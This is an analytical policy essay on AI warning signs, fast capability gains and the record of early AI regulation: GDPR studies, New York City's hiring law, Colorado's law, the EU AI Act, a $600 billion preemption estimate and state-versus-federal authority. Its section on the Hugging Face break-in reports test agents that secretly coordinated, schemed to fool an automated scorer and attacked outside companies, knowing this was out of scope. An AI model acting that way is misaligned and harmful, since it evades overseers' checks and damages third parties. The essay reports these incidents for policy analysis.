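Automated AI research may also be the hardest sign for outsiders to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, had already warned that public evidence on automated research depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Even the companies may be unsure whether the sign has appeared. Anthropic has its own early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from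 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judges it "plausible" that the company's models had crossed that threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### How fast capability has moved

The speed of change matters as much as the current position, because a half-met warning sign gives little comfort if the other half takes only six months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and aim the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, against more than 90% for people, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

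The same model scored 100%, thirty points higher, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models instead of the standard one. Etzioni had refused to count success at games as a warning sign because of the work human engineers put in. The gap suggests that such work still matters, but it matters much less than it did for AlphaGo, which could play only Go.

AI advanced just as fast in mathematics. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge worked with Claude and steered the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets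 a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Neither result shows that AI is dangerous. A proof in Lean can't deceive its checker, and mathematics involves no access to a bank or a power station. But the results do show that a forecast of slow progress is a poor basis for putting off preparation. They also fit a pattern in METR's results. Newsroom America reports that the length of task frontier models can complete had been doubling every four months, or eightfold in a year, and that the models are weaker where success is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), based on work done for METR, also reports that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

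Results are more modest on ordinary work, which involves a lot of judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them as they would a colleague. The best two averaged 65%. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tested six models in November, including the two that scored highest on its index of general capability, and none met its standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks tend to include only work that is easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models for the test.

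This is good evidence that human-level AI has not yet arrived. It is weaker evidence that AI is not dangerous, because a system that does ordinary jobs poorly can still be very good at something harmful.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began an experiment to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. Their report is the best public account, although OpenAI could redact it and the investigators looked mostly at a single week.

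In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had accidentally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents began working together on ways to fool the automated scorer into passing them, and some sacrificed their own chance of success to get information for the group. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently more to find out how the scorer worked than to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but over 90% of those active at its height joined in.

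The attack faded by 13 July, as many of the agents' runs ended and nothing they found helped them fool the scorer. The immediate damage was limited. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

Booth cites observers who see the break-in as the first real case of AI escaping human control. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, told the Associated Press that people should take it as a warning shot and stop making models smarter. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack might be the last such warning people get.

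Others blame people. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails for the test and told them to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI also set the impossible tasks and built the environment that leaked. The legal scholar Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, draws the lesson that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue.

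The investigation supports the charge of human error, but not LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked. OpenAI asked them to break into test software, but nobody asked them to organize, deceive the scorer or attack another company. The investigators found no sign that the agents were seeking power. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, much like the assistant in Etzioni's story that deletes his files to save space, except that these agents had registered that they weren't supposed to do what they did.

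Similar incidents have occurred at other companies, which suggests that one company's carelessness was not the cause. According to Veiga, Anthropic disclosed within days that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. Epoch AI reports that in October, months after the Hugging Face incident became widely known in the industry, agents in an outside company's safety test probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. Better engineering would probably have prevented each of these incidents, but companies are evidently not very good at it yet, and agents keep finding the gaps.

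None of Etzioni's four signs would have predicted the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 that same month and later failed to invent a useful training method. His signs measure how close AI is to the full range of human ability, but a model can do serious damage well before it reaches that range. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a better way to choose signs, in which experts work together to map which advances depend on which others. The aim is to find early warnings of particular harms as well as of human-level AI.

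### What researchers expect

Researchers in surveys expect human-level AI later than the people closest to the technology do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose fellows Etzioni had surveyed in 2016, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI.

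Both surveys predate the results of 2026, so they are a better guide to how opinion was moving than to what researchers think now. METR (2026), which has surveyed people about how AI tools affect their work, warns that respondents have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions accurately, and when human-level AI will arrive is an especially complicated one.

People inside the companies expect AI research to be automated much sooner. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying their employers were close to fully automating it, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Some signatories may have seen unreleased models that Epoch couldn't test. But they were self-selected, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues disagreed.

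The most specific forecast came from the AI Futures Project in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even the group member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the forecast shares that estimate's wide margin of error.

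### Was there ample time?

Etzioni said there would be ample time between the first sign and human-level AI. The length of that interval depends on which sign counts as the first and when human-level AI arrives. For the arrival date, the table uses both 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake human AI researchers, and 2047, from the 2023 survey. The 2027 date is a stand-in that may be too early, since an AI could excel at research and still lack other human abilities.

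| Sign | Year | Notice if human-level AI arrives in 2027 | Notice if it arrives in 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models pass 90% on Winograd schemas | 2019 | 8 years | 28 years |
| Chatbots can discuss most topics at length | 2023 | 4 years | 24 years |
| Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers | 2025 | 2 years | 22 years |

Twenty years might well be enough time to prepare, but two almost certainly isn't. People's use of the time so far is less encouraging. Etzioni wanted them to design robust off switches and decide what AI must never do, but no one declared in 2019 or 2023 that a canary had died and preparation should begin. Seven years after the models mastered his puzzle, OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company, and Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

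Etzioni's argument for waiting therefore no longer holds on its own terms. It depended on the absence of certain warning signs, which he called canaries, and at least one has appeared. He now recommends limiting what AI systems can reach, which is the kind of preparation he had put off until a sign appeared. People who still want to wait need a new reason, such as the harm bad rules could do or Narayanan's view that human bottlenecks will keep progress manageable. The appearance of a warning sign doesn't establish that catastrophe is likely or justify every proposed law.

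They could also say what would change their minds. It would be hard to dismiss an AI that matched the human method in a repeat of Epoch's test, or an AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff chose to use, because either would suggest that people were no longer needed to frame the problems. People who already fear the worst should also say what would change their minds. They should be less worried if agents stop breaking out when testers give them impossible tasks, or if Anthropic's pace falls back to what it was before 2026. And if AI companies still need to hire human researchers at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the date.

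## What early rules have cost and achieved

People who still want to wait can point to the harm that bad rules do, which O'Sullivan, Thierer and Furman illustrated mostly with drugs, hospitals and cars. Researchers can now examine early rules on software too, but few have been in force long enough to measure their effects.

### Europe's privacy law

The closest precedent whose effects economists have measured is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts how organizations collect, keep and use personal data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for serious violations.

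In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. These results cover only the first few months, when investors knew least about how strictly regulators would enforce the law. The comparison also overstates Europe's loss if investors moved money from the EU to the United States, because each dollar moved would count twice, as a fall in Europe and as a rise in America.

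In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many apps have hardly any users, so the exits may have done people little harm. The missing new apps matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which ones would have become popular. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that the law reduces app use, and the benefit people get from apps, by about a third in the long run, not counting any gains in privacy.

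The best data come from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), in which Mert Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud computing company to study the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. EU firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to similar American firms, roughly as if data had become 20% more expensive. But one of the law's aims was to get firms to keep less personal data, so the reduction is evidence that the law worked as well as that it imposed costs.

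The GDPR is an imperfect guide to AI rules because it applies to almost every organization that handles Europeans' data, even small ones such as dental practices. Laws on uses of AI can apply almost as widely, but a law on frontier models applies only to a handful of very rich companies. These studies are a good reason to be careful with broad rules for ordinary businesses, but they provide little evidence about a testing requirement for five to ten developers.

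The GDPR's costs are also a weak argument for stopping the states from legislating. The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (2025) cites the history of privacy regulation to argue that differing state rules are expensive. But the GDPR is one law for the whole EU, so most of its cost presumably came from its requirements rather than from differing rules.

### New York City's hiring law

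New York City's Local Law 144 has one of the longest track records of any AI rule. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The law doesn't forbid a low ratio, so it is almost purely a disclosure rule.

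For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 with published audits and 13 with notices for applicants. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell whether the rest ignored the law or had nothing to report. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

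Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city had not brought a single enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether that was harmful depends on whether the tools were fairer than the recruiters who did the work instead. The audits can't settle this because they don't cover human recruiters.

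In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to N'dure's guide for employers, three-quarters of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. The guide also says that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 in the same group. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised to improve. Through *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

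Most employers seem to have done nothing in response to Local Law 144, so it is much better evidence that early rules can achieve very little than that they do costly harm. It is also a problem for Casper and colleagues' argument that disclosure rules produce the evidence lawmakers lack, because a disclosure rule will do that only if companies can't exempt themselves and somebody competent checks that they comply. A threshold based on spending or computation makes it fairly hard for companies to exempt themselves, since a developer can't easily deny having spent $1 billion.

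### Colorado's law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan. The law was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies that built or used these systems would have had to manage the risk, assess the systems' impact, notify consumers and send certain notices to the attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but complained of its "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes.

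The law never took effect. Braidwood, who runs an AI compliance company, recounts that in 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered an injunction. Legislators then replaced the law. A senator introduced the new bill on 1 May, it passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

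The new law drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, a company that uses AI to help make an important decision must tell the person affected. If the decision goes against that person, the company has 30 days to explain the AI's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, though the company must provide this review only as far as is commercially reasonable. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

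Developers must also give their customers technical documents on a system's known limits. The new law helps individuals challenge decisions, but it drops the 2024 law's requirement that companies notify the attorney general of problems. State officials and lawmakers will therefore learn less about such problems, including how common discrimination is.

As of early December 2026, no company has had to comply with either version of Colorado's AI law. Mills (2026) reported in October that the state had suspended enforcement because of xAI's case (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and the court's order covers both versions. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) contains draft rules that would clarify what companies must do. The attorney general has until 1 January to finish them, and companies must start complying that day, so they could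 get the final rules with no time to prepare. In late October, business groups objected to the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

Crenshaw, an opponent of the 2024 law writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under it. There is no way to test that projection or to measure how much discrimination the law would have prevented.

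### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the dates. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | February 2025 | Already applies |
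| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Already applies |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images made without consent and child abuse material | Not in the 2024 law | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

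The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because its own preparations were late. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and technical standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then another in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

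Member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, states that these delays made compliance "heavier than expected" and that keeping the original date risked much higher costs.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic. Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate that compliance will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. That would be a trivial expense for a bank but a significant one for a start-up with one product and little revenue. The estimate is a forecast, since the rules haven't taken effect.

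In Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*, the economist Raghuram Rajan argues that Europe imposes compliance costs on young companies before anyone knows what a technology can do. He says Europe's weakness in generative AI "seems to speak for itself". The AI Act probably didn't cause that weakness, because American companies were already far ahead when it came into force and its most expensive requirements still don't apply. But the prospect of strict rules may have put off some investors.

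### Does revision mean the laws came too early?

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents Colorado's new AI law as an improvement on its first. Someone who thinks AI regulation is premature could reasonably answer that a state that rewrites its law before the law takes effect should have waited.

Both laws were premature in that lawmakers didn't yet know the right remedy in enough detail. The EU told companies to meet requirements that its standards bodies hadn't explained, and Colorado's governor doubted his state's law on the day he signed it. The rules that lawmakers later changed had never been in operation, so lawmakers couldn't have learned from seeing them work, and neither change came from new evidence that the harms were small.

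Still, waiting might not have helped. The Commission asked for standards more than a year before the AI Act came into force, and the standards bodies were late anyway. Without a law and a deadline, they might have taken even longer. Colorado's governor set up a working group on the flaws in the state's AI law only after signing it. Companies and officials have much less reason to work out the details of a bill that nobody expects to pass.

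The revisions also show that legislators can correct an AI law before it does much damage. Colorado eventually passed its revision in two weeks, with hardly any votes against. The EU delayed its law but also tightened it by banning "nudification" apps, which had spread since 2024. These corrections did some harm, though far less than a permanent mistake would. Some companies had presumably paid lawyers to prepare for rules that changed, and people whom the high-risk rules would have protected must wait sixteen months longer.

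It also matters who corrects early rules. Rajan argues that established companies dominate the debate while a new sector is small, which leads to excessive caution. By the time the sector is large enough to attract attention, it can shape the rules itself, and they end up too weak. Colorado rewrote its law under heavy pressure from industry and during a lawsuit by an AI company. This makes the rewrite weaker evidence that the old law was bad, though it doesn't make the new law worse.

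### The $600 billion estimate

In late 2025, Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws. Supporters could cite an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), reported by S&P Global (2025), that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion. The association lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

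The calculation is in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. The smaller of its two parts, $39 billion, is what the government would save on contractors such as consultants and accountants, who will cost it about $1.3 trillion over ten years. Wagener takes a survey finding that AI makes workers 15% more productive, assumes that overriding state laws would raise adoption by 20%, and multiplies the two to get a 3% saving. He gives no evidence for the 20%. The multiplication also works only if an extra 20% of all workers start using AI. If 40% already used it and that share rose by a fifth, to 48%, the saving would be 1.2%, or about $16 billion.

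The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He adds up the extra GDP for each year, which comes to about $3.2 trillion, and counts 17.3% of it as tax revenue.

He mistakenly credits all of this growth to overriding state laws. His comparison assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if the states kept their laws. Yet he reports in the same article that workers are already more productive with AI, in a year when 40 states had passed AI laws. If overriding those laws accounted for a fifth of AI's contribution, which would still be a lot, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion. The calculation also leaves out any harm the state laws prevent.

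Wagener had published a different total six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Saving on contractors | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra federal tax | $204 billion | $561 billion |
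| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled because Wagener switched to another forecast of AI's effect on GDP, not because of anything that happened to state laws. The total rose even though he had lowered his figure for how much AI helps workers, since it depends almost entirely on which forecast he uses.

The argument would be stronger if it started with laws that companies already have to follow. Wagener counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but a count doesn't show how burdensome they are. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, notes that few state protections had taken effect by November 2025. So the patchwork could not yet have cost very much, though Wagener may be right that it would cost more as laws accumulated and began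 to conflict.

### What nobody has measured

The evidence is thinnest for the laws most relevant to the argument about extinction. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on frontier developers, but no one seems to have publicly measured what compliance costs them or studied what the developers' disclosures have revealed.

Compliance probably costs the largest developers little, because they had already made many of the same commitments voluntarily. Even if it cost one of them $10 million a year, that would be 1% of a $1 billion research budget. But the benefit may be small for the same reason. If a rule only requires a company to publish what it was already publishing, the public learns more than it would have without the rule only once the company would otherwise have stopped.

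Evidence about rules on ordinary uses of AI should come sooner. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in their official layoff notices whether AI was involved, which could help settle how many jobs AI is eliminating. If the court lets Colorado's law take effect, economists could compare employers there with employers in neighbouring states before and after January 2027, much as Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with American ones.

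## Whether the states or Congress should make the rules

States and cities wrote most of the American AI rules now in dispute, and many people who call those rules premature want Congress to override them. But who should regulate AI is a separate question from when. Blocking state AI laws without replacing them amounts to waiting, while replacing them with a federal standard would still leave companies with duties, set by Congress instead of the states.

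The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 was a policy of waiting. Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *AI Federalism* that it would have virtually eliminated targeted state regulation of AI and "replaced it with nothing". Most supporters said that Congress would pass federal rules later. Bullock thinks the ban would have made federal rules less likely, because members who wanted them would have had less to offer in exchange.

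An objection to state laws isn't necessarily an argument for federal ones. The Free State Foundation (2026) complains that state legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of regulating such a new technology, but members of Congress have had no more time to do so.

People hold at least four positions. In *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026), the legal scholar David Rubenstein thinks states may have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Dean Ball proposes federal transparency rules that would displace some state laws. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *We Still Need a Moratorium on State AI Regulation* calls for Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) report in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, vetoed a broad AI bill in 2025.

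| | States decide | Congress decides |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | Rubenstein | Ball |
| Wait | Youngkin | Institute for Policy Innovation |

The table includes Youngkin for his veto, which doesn't show what he would want Congress to do. The veto made one state wait and left its next legislature free to change course, whereas a federal moratorium makes all fifty states wait, including those whose voters want rules.

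### The case for one national rule

Companies complain most about having to follow many sets of rules. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) points out that a start-up with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. If a legal review cost $10,000 per state, twelve would cost $120,000, which would matter far more to a company of five people than to Google. Alvarez accepts that small firms may have a point, but thinks large ones would gain at least as much from preemption, because it would also free them from state scrutiny.

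Frazier mainly argues that a company can change a chatbot's features for each state but can't train fifty versions of a frontier model. A single training run can last for months, and training even two versions would be a billion-dollar undertaking. If California dictates how a company trains its model, people in Ohio get the same model, and they can't vote out California's legislators. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier compares this to New York's practice, before the Constitution, of charging ships that passed through its waters. Thierer made a related complaint to a House subcommittee in 2025, warning in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that states are importing European-style rules and may apply them in an even more costly and confusing way.

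But few state laws dictate how developers train their models. A developer that publishes a safety plan for California can send New York much the same document. Frazier's argument would have applied better to SB 1047, which imposed duties before training began.

National security is another reason for federal rules. Frazier notes that AI has made biological weapons easier to create, and a pathogen released in one state won't stay there. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that federal agencies can hire experts on dangerous models more easily than states can, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already employs some. These points support federal action, but they give less reason to stop the states while Congress does nothing, because a state's testing rule doesn't prevent a federal agency from running its own tests. Frazier disagrees, arguing that Congress's inaction on a national matter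 doesn't entitle the states to regulate it.

### The case for the states

The best-known argument for state experiments comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, the 1932 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's requirement for a licence to make and sell ice. Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country".

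Frazier's point about training is, in effect, that "without risk to the rest of the country" isn't true of frontier models. The phrase fits laws on uses much better, since a Colorado rule about hiring mostly affects people who apply for jobs in Colorado. Brandeis's example also shows that experiments can be bad ones. Oklahoma could refuse a licence if existing companies already made enough ice, and Furman fears the same from a licensing body for AI.

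Supporters of state laws also doubt that Congress will act. EFF, a digital rights group, opposed the 2025 moratorium because it would have kept states from stepping in for ten years even if Congress did nothing. State legislators wrote in an open letter that they would welcome a strong federal law on privacy or AI, "but we all know this is unlikely". Alvarez blames the industry for part of the delay, because companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws have opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules.

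When states regulate AI differently, Congress can compare the results and copy whatever works. Utah, for example, has let companies try out AI under light supervision, while California has asked more of them. But someone has to measure the results, and New York City's hiring law shows how easily a government can run an experiment and learn very little. Frazier sensibly suggests that states build independent evaluations and sunset clauses into their laws. Even good evaluation may not help much with frontier models, because if a few developers follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, researchers will have no unregulated models for comparison.

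### How far state laws conflict

Campaigners for preemption often cite the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the states. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState.ai, counted 1,208 in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. But it found that only 144 became law, and most of those place no duties on AI companies. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, cites a slightly earlier count of 136 laws, of which 26 directly regulated AI companies. Other bills set up research programmes or deal with government's own use of AI. Government use was by far the most common topic in 2025, according to AEI's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*.

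In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviews the bills and estimates that 40% weren't really about AI, that 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for developers, and that about 80% of state bills never pass. If those shares are independent, 1,000 bills would produce about twelve laws that bind developers.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* gives a narrower count, as does a professional association's tracker that the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites. The 2025 totals depend heavily on what each group includes.

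| What the count includes | Bills | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything related to AI (MultiState.ai) | 1,208 | 144 |
| Bills that could affect private-sector AI (Future of Privacy Forum) | 210 | 20 |
| General rules for private organizations only, up to July (Consumer Federation of America) | 56 | 6 |

The low counts can mislead too. Colorado's 2024 law alarmed companies across the country, though it adds only one to a count. A count of laws on developers also leaves out duties on the banks, hospitals and employers that use AI. And according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, so companies have more to keep track of each year.

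These numbers don't show whether the laws conflict. Two laws conflict in the strict sense only if a company can't obey both. If one state required developers to train their models to even out results between racial groups and another banned such training, no single model could comply with both laws. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote that conflict over model development was plausible but hadn't happened.

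Most of the laws states have passed since then overlap. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots. Most of the 14 build on laws that California and New York passed in 2025, which require warnings that a chatbot isn't human and safeguards against self-harm. The states differ on age checks, and Republican-backed bills tend to be stricter about them. A company can comply with every state's law by following the strictest version, or by checking ages only where a state requires it. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier AI bill that follows the California and New York frontier laws but adds a yearly outside audit, which a developer can pay for without breaking California law.

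Hayden calls this an emerging consensus, which slightly overstates the agreement. States with the same concerns can still write different definitions and deadlines, and a start-up has to read every law to find out how similar they are. So the patchwork of state laws is a real expense, especially for small firms, but the laws mostly don't impose conflicting requirements.

### How federal law displaces state law

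The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even when a state's law conflicts with it. Courts decide whether a federal law displaces a state one by asking what Congress intended. In *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain the ways federal law can displace state law.

In express preemption, a federal law includes a clause that displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services".

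Congress can also displace state law without such a clause. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules, as with nuclear safety, or where the federal interest is dominant enough. Conflict preemption applies where a company can't comply with both laws, or where the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to do. A stricter state rule could therefore be preempted if Congress deliberately set a ceiling on regulation. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

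Field preemption requires a substantial body of federal rules. Under one Senate bill, a federal centre would help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, suggests that this could let the agencies occupy the whole field of AI. That seems doubtful, because voluntary advice leaves states plenty of room to make their own rules.

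All of these routes start with Congress. An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials, so it can't void a state statute by itself. As Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws didn't claim to do so. It told officials to sue states and look for grants they could withhold. The threat to withhold grants is also limited, because only Congress can authorize new conditions on federal money, as Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains.

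Broadband Breakfast reports EPIC's claim that no agency can override state AI laws. That claim is too broad as a general rule, because Congress could give an agency that power.

Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress can't simply forbid states to legislate in a field, and must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors. It is unclear how much federal regulation this requires, since the 1978 airline law mostly removed rules. But the ruling is a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to doubt a moratorium on state laws without a federal scheme.

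### State laws that burden interstate commerce

Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down a state law that interferes too much with trade between states, even where Congress has done nothing. The doctrine mainly bans protectionism, so a state couldn't burden AI developers elsewhere while exempting its own. Jed Stiglitz, a Cornell law professor, told Axios that it is difficult to see such discrimination as the purpose of state AI laws.

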